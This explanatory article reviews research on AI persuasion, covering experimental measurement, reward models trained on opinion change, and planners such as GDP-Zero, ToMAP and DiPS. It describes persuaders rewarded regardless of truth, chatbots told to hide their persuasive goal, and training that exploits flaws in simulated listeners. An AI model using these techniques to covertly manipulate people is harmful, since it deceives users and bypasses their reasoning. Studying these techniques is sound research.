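# Can conversational AI learn to persuade people through tone and the course of a conversation?

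## What it means for a chatbot to persuade, and how the effect is measured

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. It can be honest, as when a nurse talks a patient into a vaccination, or dishonest, as when a swindler talks someone out of their savings. Manipulation is the narrower term for persuasion that deceives people, bypasses their reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. Researchers have found that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift people's views on politics, conspiracy theories and good causes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already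 use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to the user. The user's words may show mood or doubt, and the chatbot could in principle choose each reply for its likely effect on what the user says next. Whether chatbots can learn to do this well involves three questions. Can a system predict how a listener (the person it is trying to persuade, or a model standing in for a person) will react? Can it learn to act on that prediction? And does acting on it persuade real people?

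Different ways of measuring persuasion can give different results. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a persuader tries to steer a listener towards one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The listener is won over by two specific facts, but chooses a different proposal if the persuader reveals everything. In one experiment, the listener was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. When the researchers showed OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, what the program knew and wanted, o3 won 65% of games. When o3 had to find this out by asking, it won 6%, below the 10% that the researchers took as chance, while human persuaders won 29%. When people with assigned preferences played the listener instead, o3 won 51% of the games in which it had to ask.

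Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without this kind of planning, for example through rhetoric. People may also have volunteered information, which the program never did. o3 is an old model by now and newer ones may plan better, but success in persuading people still does not prove that a chatbot worked out what they were thinking.

### Facts, tone and path

A made-up conversation helps distinguish the things a chatbot can vary. A woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a plan to close Mill Street to cars because her mother runs a shop there. The chatbot argues for the plan, answering that shop takings rose in a neighbouring town after a similar closure.

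The chatbot could change only the facts in that answer by keeping its manner but claiming instead that vans could still deliver until ten each morning. It could change only the tone, which covers warmth, confidence, emotion and formality, by making the claim about takings more gently, perhaps opening with "It makes sense to worry about your mum's shop." It could change only the conversational path, the sequence of moves and replies, by asking the woman what worries her most and waiting for her answer before making the claim about takings in the original tone.

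In practice, changing one of the three can change the others. A question about her worries invites new facts about them, and a warm sentence takes up room that a claim could have filled. So an experimenter who instructs a chatbot to be empathetic may get fewer claims as well as a kinder tone, and can't tell which of the two mattered unless someone counts the claims.

### How a model learns from a reward

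A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but not especially good at answering people. All later training is called post-training, and *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes its usual stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations so that it imitates good replies. They then show people several replies to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward.

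A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

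In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that developers can repeat the cycle, using new human judgements of the updated model's replies to refine the reward model. Developers don't have to specify how the language model should get a high score, so if the reward measures how far a listener's opinion moves, training favours whatever moves it, whether that is a sound argument, a soothing voice or a false statistic.

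The timing of the reward affects whether a model learns to persuade through the course of a conversation. Scoring each reply alone favours the one that looks best immediately. Asking the shopkeeper's daughter about her worries does not persuade her by itself, so a model won't learn to ask unless the reward accounts for what happens later in the conversation. A simpler way to use a reward model is to leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies, and send the one with the highest score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using a reward model that predicted belief change to choose among at least 12 drafts at each step.

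### The standard experiment

A high reward is only a prediction that a chatbot will persuade people, so researchers test it with a randomised experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical design in their contest between AI and expert humans. Participants first rated their agreement with a UK policy stance by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each person either to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes and six turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and the reply to it. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with the stance again.

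The persuasive effect is the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The treated group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, so the effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. Without a control group, a researcher would have reported the full 17-point rise from 45 to 62, including seven points that had nothing to do with the persuasion. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it leaves the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation they had.

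One reason a control group's scores may rise is regression to the mean. Someone whose usual view is about 40 may answer 30 one morning by chance, and their next answer will probably be closer to 40. Yu and Chen (2015) demonstrated this effect in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness, were told that a group rating existed but never saw it, and rated the faces again half an hour later. Under the field's common method of analysis, the students appeared to have moved towards the group's opinion, even though they could not have known what it was. This happened because the computer had tended to assign lower group ratings to faces that a student had rated high, and those high ratings then fell through regression to the mean. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen took the first rating into account.

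Persuasion studies can mistake random changes in ratings for persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot argued for a claim if the participant had rated it at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. This rule is sensible because there is little point in persuading people of what they already believe, but it means that random variation will tend to move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for. The study accounts for this drift with control participants, who rated one claim while discussing an unrelated topic. *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials* (Kypri, 2020) describes a similar problem in medicine. Patients tend to seek help when they are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway, so similar improvement under two treatments does not show that either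 works. Likewise, if researchers compare two chatbots only with each other, similar changes in belief do not show that either chatbot is persuasive.

Even with a control group, asking people for a rating before the conversation makes the estimate more precise. Opinions vary enormously to begin with, and knowing where each person started removes much of that noise. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that detecting a small effect takes about 1,000 people with a final rating alone and 200 to 600 with both. Researchers had worried that people asked twice would stick to their first answer, or guess the study's purpose and answer to suit it. Jordan and colleagues tested this on 13,163 US adults and found that measured effects shrank slightly, but judged the added precision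 worth it in most cases.

Participants guessing the study's purpose is probably a bigger problem with chatbots than with the brief survey questions in those tests. Someone who has just read ten minutes of one-sided argument can tell what the study is about, but someone in a neutral chat cannot, so comparing the two groups does not remove the effect of guessing.

An average shift of 10 points can also mean either that everyone moved by 10 or that a few people moved by 50. Moore and colleagues asked participants for a new rating after every chatbot message and found that about half barely moved, while the rest shifted early and then moved partway back. Repeated ratings are the most direct evidence of how opinions change during a conversation, though asking the same question five times may itself alter the answers.

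### Four outcomes

Some studies do not measure whether anyone's opinion changes. The easiest outcome to measure is a judge's preference. A person, or more often another language model, reads two candidate replies and picks the more persuasive one. This is quick enough to use for training, but the judge is usually not the person the reply is meant to persuade.

Listeners' ratings of how persuasive a message seemed do not reliably show whether it changed their minds, although *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the research on persuasion by language models relies on such ratings. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) count only the change in a participant's position from before reading to after. A reader can admire an essay without changing their opinion, or be persuaded by one they call weak. The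 ratings do carry some information, since a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. But people who already favour a message's conclusion are likely to rate the message highly too, which would produce a correlation even if the message changed nobody's mind. A correlation across people also does not show which of two messages would persuade more of them, which is what a designer wants to know. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that perceived effectiveness may overstate real success.

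A simulated listener, a language model playing the person, gives something closer to an opinion. It states a belief before and after, and it can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but its beliefs may not change for the same reasons people's do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters mark the replies that changed their minds, and had eight models play the poster. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the replies had succeeded. Some of these errors may reflect how hard it is for anyone to predict whether a particular stranger will change their mind. A bigger problem for research on tone is that the models gave emotional appeals less weight than the real posters did, and confident wording, which helped with people, made no reliable difference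 to the models.

Moore and colleagues also tested a persuader that only repeated, turn after turn, that the claim was true (or false). They compared it with five leading models, using simulated listeners. With two kinds of listener built by prompting a language model, the repetitive persuader ranked first and second out of the six. It ranked last with a listener that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by rules of probability. A chatbot trained on an easily persuaded listener could therefore learn tactics that would not work on people. Simulated people can also be unrealistically polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which studied customer service rather than persuasion, found that GPT-4o playing a customer was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for real customers.

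*Ψ-Bench* (2026), by contrast, offers some evidence that simulated listeners can respond like real people. It gave simulated listeners profiles that real participants had written of themselves, and the same persuader scored about equally well with both groups. But a judge model assigned the scores, so the match shows that the conversations looked similar to the judge, not that the two groups' opinions changed similarly. How closely simulated listeners match real people also depends on the model used. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT simulator reacted far less than real users did when an assistant challenged their position, while another GPT model and two Claude models came closer.

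Of these outcomes, stated attitude, measured in a randomised experiment, is the first to show that a conversation changed what people say they believe. It is still a self-report, usually from a paid participant who agreed to sit through the conversation, and it does not show what that person will do.

Researchers have also measured persuasion through actions, by counting signatures on real petitions and money given away from a study bonus. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and signatures, and found almost no correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (r = 0.05). With only 15 data points, this analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. But a second study with eight persuasion strategies found no significant correlation either. Instructing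 models to supply information about the issue raised support for a petition more than other instructions did, but it did not raise signatures more.

Actions are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, because people can act without changing their minds. In the petition experiments, the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot was largely getting sympathisers to act. Signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus is also a minor commitment, so we can infer little from these results about whether a chatbot could change someone's vote or medical decisions.

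Researchers report all of these results in percentage points, which adds to the confusion. Ten points can mean an average shift of 10 on an attitude scale, 10 more signatures per hundred people, or an extra 10 pence given out of every pound.

### Follow-ups

Most experiments take the final rating within minutes of the conversation, when researchers can't tell a lasting change of mind from a polite concession or the passing effect of having just read one side of a case. Asking again later helps to distinguish them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the contest with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

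The small remainder is some evidence of real persuasion, since people who had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to keep it up for most of a year. But follow-ups can bias the comparison if more unpersuaded people drop out of one group than the other. In their attitude studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to the AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates.

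## Systems that plan a conversation and model the listener

To build a program that chooses each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, researchers usually model the conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical tool for planning a series of choices. The state is the conversation so far. The action is the persuader's next move, usually a dialogue act (a broad type of move, such as an emotional appeal or a question) that a language model then puts into words. The transition is the listener's reply, which the persuader can predict but not control. The reward is a number for the outcome, for example 1 if the listener donates to a charity and 0 otherwise.

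The program looks for the actions that bring the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards after successive exchanges, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a donation worth 1 in the third exchange adds 0.81 to the total. An opening question can therefore earn credit for a donation two exchanges later.

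The listener's replies also depend on their beliefs and mood, but the persuader sees only the words. Any system that plans a conversation therefore needs some model of the listener, and most recent systems use a language model to provide it.

### PersuasionForGood

Much of this work starts from PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 text conversations between pairs of online workers (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *Persuasion for Good*, 2019). In each pair, one person chosen at random tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategy, while listeners knew only that they would discuss a charity. Afterwards each person privately entered a donation, and 54% of listeners gave something.

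The researchers then labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations, using ten strategies. Seven are appeals, in which the persuader uses logic, appeals to emotion, cites the charity's credibility, makes a small request before a larger one, promises to donate, tells a personal story or explains how to donate. The other three are questions about whether the listener knows the charity, what they think of it and what experience they have of giving. Later systems based their dialogue acts on these labels, and *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) applied the scheme, which was developed for conversations between people, to conversations with a chatbot.

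Human persuaders tended to establish credibility first, then use logical and emotional appeals, and give donation information towards the end, but this doesn't show that the order works. Across all listeners, only donation information was significantly linked with giving, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to give may have asked how to do it. Emotional appeals were linked with more donations among extroverted listeners, though the researchers treat this result as tentative because the sample is small. Persuaders also chose their own strategies, so they may have made more appeals to reluctant listeners, which would make the appeals look less effective than they were.

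Agreeing to donate did not reliably predict donating. Wang and colleagues report that, among the listeners who agreed during the conversation to donate, 88 (43%) gave nothing and 22 (11%) gave less than they had promised. A system rewarded for what the listener says in the chat would count all of these people as successes.

### GDP-Zero

In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) trained a program on such data to predict what a human persuader would do next. It got the next dialogue act right only 18% to 25% of the time. Different persuaders do different things in the same position, and nobody knows which of them is right. The team therefore built GDP-Zero, a planner that needs no training and instead simulates how the conversation might continue. It used the version of ChatGPT available in April 2023, which is far behind current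 models, so its results are mostly of historical interest. But its steps still show clearly what looking ahead in a conversation involves.

GDP-Zero chooses among seven acts: a logical, emotional or credibility appeal, a question about the charity, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". Yu and colleagues left out personal stories and promises to donate, which do not suit a chatbot.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became famous through programs that play the board game Go. The current conversation is the root of a tree, each branch is an act the persuader could choose, and further branches are acts that could follow it. The program works its way through the tree many times, and each pass begins with selection. At each point s in the tree, the program follows the act a with the highest score on this formula:

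PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average outcome of the act so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the number of tries for all acts at that point. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours acts it has seldom tried. Suppose c is 1, act A has a Q of 0.6 after three tries, and act B has a Q of 0.5 after one. There are four tries in all, and the square root of 4 is 2. A scores 0.6 + 2/4 = 1.1 and B scores 0.5 + 2/2 = 1.5, so the program explores B, which has a lower average but has been tried only once.

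When the program reaches an unexplored point, it expands the tree by prompting ChatGPT 15 times for the next act. It counts how often each act is chosen, adds one to every count, and converts the counts to probabilities, so an act that never appears in the answers still gets 1/22, or about 5%. Go-playing programs multiply the second half of the selection formula by such probabilities to steer the search towards promising moves. The formula published by Yu and colleagues omits them, so it is unclear how much they influenced the search.

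ChatGPT also writes the persuader's message for each act along the route and then, with the roles swapped, the listener's reply. GDP-Zero stores only the sequence of acts at each point, and collects up to three versions of the conversation that could have led there. An ordinary tree search would store one reply and build on it, so a single odd reply could spoil every later branch.

The program evaluates the position by adding a line that asks whether the listener would be interested in donating, then having ChatGPT answer ten times as the listener. It scores a refusal as −1, a negative reaction as −0.5, a neutral one as 0, a positive one as 0.5 and a donation as 1, and averages the ten scores. For example, four donations, three positive reactions, two neutral replies and one negative reaction would average 0.5.

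In the last step, backpropagation, the program passes the result back along the route and updates the visit counts and averages. If B's second try scores 0.1, its average falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With five visits in all, A now scores 0.6 + 2.24/4 = 1.16 and B scores 0.3 + 2.24/3 = 1.05, so the program returns to A on the next pass. After a fixed number of passes, GDP-Zero picks the act with the most visits and sends the best-scoring wording it has already generated for that act.

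Yu and colleagues first had ChatGPT compare replies at 154 points in 20 PersuasionForGood conversations. It preferred GDP-Zero's reply to plain ChatGPT's 59.32% of the time when the search ran 50 simulations, which took 740 seconds. With the same settings but only 10 simulations, which took 36 seconds, it preferred GDP-Zero's reply 50.86% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Giving untried acts a more optimistic starting score raised the 10-simulation result to 57.79% without adding time. The search seemed to help most with reluctant listeners. ChatGPT preferred its replies 71% of the time after a negative reaction and 59% after a positive one.

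ChatGPT was an unreliable judge, however. When both replies were identical, it chose the first one 95% of the time, so the team shuffled the order. It also tended to choose longer replies. More seriously, ChatGPT also simulated the listener during the planner's search. If it was wrong about what persuades people, the search would select replies that exploited the error, and the evaluation would not reveal it.

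The team also tested GDP-Zero on people. Because 12 minutes is too long to wait for a reply, this version ran only 10 simulations and took about 35 seconds. Forty people rated GDP-Zero, 35 rated plain ChatGPT, and 36 rated RAP. RAP is an older planner that follows rules drawn from expert knowledge, and here it used ChatGPT to write its messages. The average donation probability was 0.79 for GDP-Zero, 0.73 for ChatGPT and 0.72 for RAP. Yu and colleagues do not mark these differences as significant, and the answers varied so much that the gap between GDP-Zero and ChatGPT is smaller than its standard error. The scores also come from survey answers, not actual donations, and PersuasionForGood had already shown how many people promise money and then don't give it.

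GDP-Zero got significantly higher ratings for being convincing. People also rated it less manipulative, at 2.29 on a five-point scale against 2.96 for ChatGPT and 2.64 for RAP, which is surprising because it did the most planning. Its timing may explain part of this. Compared with plain ChatGPT, it asked for money less often in the first five turns and more often in the next five, so people heard more of the case before the request. However, the rating only measures the manipulation people noticed, and someone who has been skilfully manipulated may not notice.

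### ToMAP

GDP-Zero runs a new search before every reply. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) instead trained a small language model to persuade without searching. ToMAP stands for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader; theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes. The model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a small fraction of the size of leading models. Two additions help it keep track of the listener.

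The counterclaim predictor is a prompt for the persuader to list reasons why someone might hold the opposite view, of which the system keeps three. The attitude predictor, a separate small network, reads the conversation and estimates how far the listener agrees with each counterclaim. In a debate about the office of the US Vice President, for example, the persuader's instructions included an estimated agreement of 7 out of 8 with the counterclaim that the Vice President is first in line to replace the President, and 4 out of 8 with the one about casting the deciding vote in the Senate. The persuader can use these estimates to identify which objection the listener holds less firmly.

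The attitude predictor chose the right one of five attitudes 59.57% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 39.69% of the time when simply asked, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The predictor learned from about 25,000 examples, all from conversations with one simulated listener, a model called Qwen2.5-7B.

That same listener supplied the reward. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so after each exchange the listener rated both, from 0 for "disagree" to 4 for "agree". The agreement score S combines the two:

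S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A listener that partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3) has a score of 0.25. If a message raises the score, its reward is the rise divided by the room that was left for one:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

For a fall, the formula divides by S before instead. A rise from 0.25 to 0.40, in a doubtful listener, gives a reward of 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, while an equal rise from 0.75 to 0.90, in a mostly convinced one, gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, three times as much. (These are round numbers; the real scores move in steps of 0.125.) Han and colleagues chose this rule because they expected listeners who already agree to be harder to move further. Smaller terms in the reward cover format, length and repetition, and none depends on whether the persuader's claims are true.

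The researchers reward ToMAP for each message right after the listener's next reply, because they found it hard to train the model on whole conversations. This is like setting the discount factor to zero in a decision process. ToMAP can learn to respond well to the listener's current position, but the reward doesn't encourage it to ask a question whose benefit comes three messages later.

The table shows how far each persuader moved three simulated listeners after each side had sent three messages. The figures are percentage points of agreement, averaged over three sets of debate topics.

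| Persuader | Qwen2.5 (used in training) | LLaMa3.1 (unfamiliar) | Phi-4 (unfamiliar) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B model | 8.44 | 5.38 | 21.47 | 11.76 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.70 | 12.88 | 16.21 | 14.60 |
| ToMAP | 19.19 | 11.25 | 21.99 | 17.48 |
| GPT-4o | 10.16 | 3.25 | 24.20 | 12.54 |

ToMAP has the best average of the four, but its advantage varies by listener. With LLaMa3.1 as the listener, it did worse than plain reinforcement learning on all three sets of topics, though still twice as well as the untrained model. With Phi-4, it beat plain reinforcement learning but did only about as well as the untrained model, and worse than GPT-4o, which had none of this training. One plausible reason is that ToMAP's attitude predictor had learned only from conversations with Qwen.

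ToMAP did better in other tests. Against two larger unfamiliar listeners, it averaged 11.77 points, compared with 9.77 for reinforcement learning alone and 3.33 for the untrained model. A version built on a different 3-billion-parameter model also beat reinforcement learning alone on average, though not with every listener and topic. The skills seem to transfer better to some new language models than to others.

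Han and colleagues also tested how much the model of the listener contributed, using the simulated listener from training. Giving the untrained model the counterclaims and estimated attitudes made almost no difference. The shift was 8.18 points, compared with 8.44 without them. Training with counterclaims but no attitudes produced a shift of 11.86, less than the 14.70 from reinforcement learning without either. Training with both produced 19.19. Replacing the estimated attitudes with the listener's actual ones raised this only to 19.42, so even rough estimates were enough for this listener. A system can therefore predict what a simulated listener thinks and learn to act on the prediction.

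The benefit grew in longer debates. Over ten rounds, the model trained with plain reinforcement learning stopped improving after about the third, while ToMAP kept improving and finished 10.64 points ahead. Plain reinforcement learning had also made the model repeat itself more, and a list of objections gives a persuader more to talk about. ToMAP's continued gains may come as much from having fresh arguments as from any skill in ordering them.

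### Do the simulated listeners agree with people?

Han and colleagues argue that a simulated listener is a fair stand-in for a human one. To test this, human experts read 100 of ToMAP's debates and judged the listener's final attitude from the text alone. Their judgments matched the attitude the simulated listener had reported 78% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.725. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.

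This is a useful check, because a model's replies might sound sceptical even when its self-report shows full agreement. But the experts were judging the model's attitude, and nobody tried to change the experts' own attitudes. They could recognise that an argument had persuaded the model without being persuaded by it themselves.

A better test compares the model's reaction to an argument with a person's reaction to the same argument. Chen and colleagues did this with ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that also supplied ToMAP's training topics, and found that agreement between models and posters (kappa) ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 across eight models. The models' reactions matched one another considerably more than they matched the posters'. That could explain why a persuader trained on one model often works on another. It also means that success with several simulated listeners is weaker evidence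 than it looks. However, the comparison covers single replies rather than conversations, and the models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written.

These differences affect what a persuader learns. ToMAP used more common ground, concessions and early rebuttals than the untrained model, and less rhetoric and social pressure. Han and colleagues describe this style as more logical and attentive. That may be right, but the style may also reflect the simulated listeners ToMAP trained on. In the ChangeMyView data, replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded real posters 42% of the time and simulated posters 24% of the time, although such replies made up only 1% of the sample, so these figures are imprecise. Real posters also responded better to replies that introduced material absent from their post, while simulated posters responded better to replies that stayed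 close to it. If simulated listeners undervalue emotion and novelty, a persuader trained on them will learn to do without both, and its style will be weak evidence of which tone works on people.

### Choosing a strategy for each listener

A system could also try to learn what kind of person it is talking to. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) added an estimate of the listener's personality to the state. PersuasionForGood participants had filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values and way of making decisions. The researchers turned these into 81 numbers and trained a network to estimate them from the latest messages after every exchange. The persuader chose among 27 dialogue acts and usually sent a matching sentence from the original human conversations. The language model Mistral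 7B played the listener.

Unlike ToMAP, this system can learn to choose acts that help only later in the conversation. It uses Q-learning, which values an act at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best act that can follow. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a question that brings no immediate reward but leads to a position valued at 0.8 has a value of 0.79. The reward is also closer to what a charity would care about. It weights agreement and donation size at 0.4 each, and subtracts a penalty for changes of mind, weighted at 0.2. Versions that used the personality estimate generally received more reward, and the penalty reduced the predicted changes of mind.

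The results are totals of predictions by three small networks, which estimated agreement, donations and changes of mind from the text. No people took part in the evaluation or donated money. The networks predicted poorly on the PersuasionForGood data, explaining 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement (not distinguishable from zero). Since the persuader was also trained on these predictions, a high total may only show that it had learned to produce text that the networks scored highly.

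The listener had problems too. In a sample conversation from Zeng and colleagues, the persuader asks how much the listener would like to donate. The listener replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and adding that the money could feed five children for a month. The system records this reply as an offer to donate.

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) did involve people. Its system, Dialogue Policy Selection, plays an emergency operator who contacts residents during a wildfire and urges them to leave. The system has a set of persuasion styles, each drawn from recorded conversations with one type of resident, such as Bob, who does not want to interrupt his work, or Ross, a driver stranded with a van full of elderly passengers. After each message from the resident, it uses a form of Q-learning to pick the style to guide its next reply. The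 reward is 1 if the resident finally agrees to leave and 0 if not.

Each style has its own tone and content, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also provides less evidence about the course of a conversation than its design suggests. DiPS can change style at any point, but each recorded conversation it learned from used only one style, so it had no examples of whether switching partway helps or confuses people.

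Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with a plain language model and with a model that looked up examples of what earlier operators had said. With simulated residents, DiPS succeeded in 63% of conversations, compared with 81% for the plain model and 78% for the model with examples. When people played the residents and talked to all three systems in random order, DiPS did best, succeeding in 79% of conversations, compared with 74% for the plain model and 68% for the model with examples.

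This reversal is based on small numbers. The percentages for people are averages over nine characters, some of whom only two or three participants chose to play. Across all conversations, people agreed to leave in 44 out of 54 with DiPS and 42 out of 54 with the plain model, a difference too small to show that DiPS is better. The simulated result is based on only 27 conversations per system, so chance in both the human and simulated results may have contributed to the reversal.

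The researchers suspected that their simulated residents were unrealistic and rewrote them. Ross, for example, would now agree to leave only once he had a definite plan for transport. With the new residents, DiPS succeeded 92% of the time and the plain model 88%, which matched their ranking in the tests with people. But the team had already seen the human results when it made these changes, and it improved the instructions for DiPS at the same time, so the match is not an independent check on the new simulation. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the improved DiPS on people.

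The rewritten simulation did suggest that a poor choice of strategy can make persuasion less likely to succeed. The success rate fell to 51% when the operator kept to a style that did not fit the resident, and was 69% to 78% when the style was picked at random, depending on the set-up. The model with no assigned style did better than all of these. On these figures, avoiding an unsuitable style matters much more than finding the best one.

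Zhang and colleagues also looked at earlier conversations in which human operators persuaded 89% of residents, compared with 72% for the automated systems with the same four characters. The comparison is loose because experimenters played the residents in the earlier study, using recorded lines. Much of the gap came from Ross, whom human operators persuaded in 27 of 29 conversations and the automated systems in 9 of 18. Better tone or timing would not have fixed one of these failures, in which the plain model told Ross that no rescue vehicle was available and that he would have to get passengers with walkers and wheelchairs out by himself. A human operator in the same position had sent a van.

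Even the human test was role-play. The participants were in no danger and had no home to lose, so they gave up nothing by agreeing to leave.

### Weaknesses that training can exploit

An inaccurate simulated listener does more harm in training than in a one-off test, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including tactics that exploit weaknesses real people don't have.

Moore and colleagues, whose repetitive persuader did well against simulated listeners, found some extreme cases among those listeners. In a debate about internet censorship, one listener's belief started at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's arguments left it there, while bare repetition raised it to 0.92. Some listeners also favoured one side. When GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, a listener went from 0.01 to 0.93. When the same listener started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite,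 its belief did not move. A persuader practising on this listener would earn large rewards for arguing one side and none for arguing the other, whatever it said.

Playing the listener seems to make models easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues asked their eight models to judge each reply twice, once as the original poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction. All eight were more easily persuaded as the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrongly reported a change of mind in 38% of its judgements as the poster and 9% as an observer. As an observer, however, it missed most of the real changes of mind.

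Simulated people can also be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a customer-service chatbot solved 63.6% of real customers' problems but up to 77.8% of simulated customers'. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start and kept cooperating when the chatbot made mistakes. A persuasive system that practises on such listeners has little incentive to learn to ask questions, which would be a serious gap if it is meant to learn from the course of a conversation.

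Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener that stores its beliefs outside the language model, in a small network that links the claim under debate to three or four supporting beliefs. It splits each message into points, treats each point as evidence for or against particular beliefs, and updates the network before a language model writes the reply. A judge model scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for an ordinary simulated listener. But when the researchers gave it real participants' starting beliefs, it predicted their final beliefs barely better than the ordinary listener did, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145.

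Moore and colleagues leave to future work whether a persuader that learns from simulated listeners can persuade real people. The alternative is to base the reward on recorded changes in people's opinions.

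## A reward model trained on real changes of opinion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for risks, took this approach with researchers from Oxford and other universities. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 19 language models argued for 707 political positions. One position was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the strongest available in spring 2025 but are now well behind the best.

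The experiments used the standard design, with a control group and ratings before and after the conversation. Participants also explained their starting view in writing. The persuasive conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the chatbot had instructions not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

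The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), gives the sample as nearly 77,000 participants. The exact figure, 76,977, counts people once for each experiment they joined, and there were 42,357 individuals. Repeat participation matters little for comparisons within an experiment, because software assigned everyone afresh each time. However, people who came back had already read a debrief explaining that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

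### How the system chose its replies

The first experiment supplied the training data: 56,283 conversations and the change in opinion that followed each one. The researchers cut every conversation into partial ones, so a three-turn conversation became three examples (the first turn, the first two, and all three). They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would move by the end.

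To stop the reward model from fitting quirks of the training data, the researchers also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. The system did not use its predictions of what participants would say next to choose a reply.

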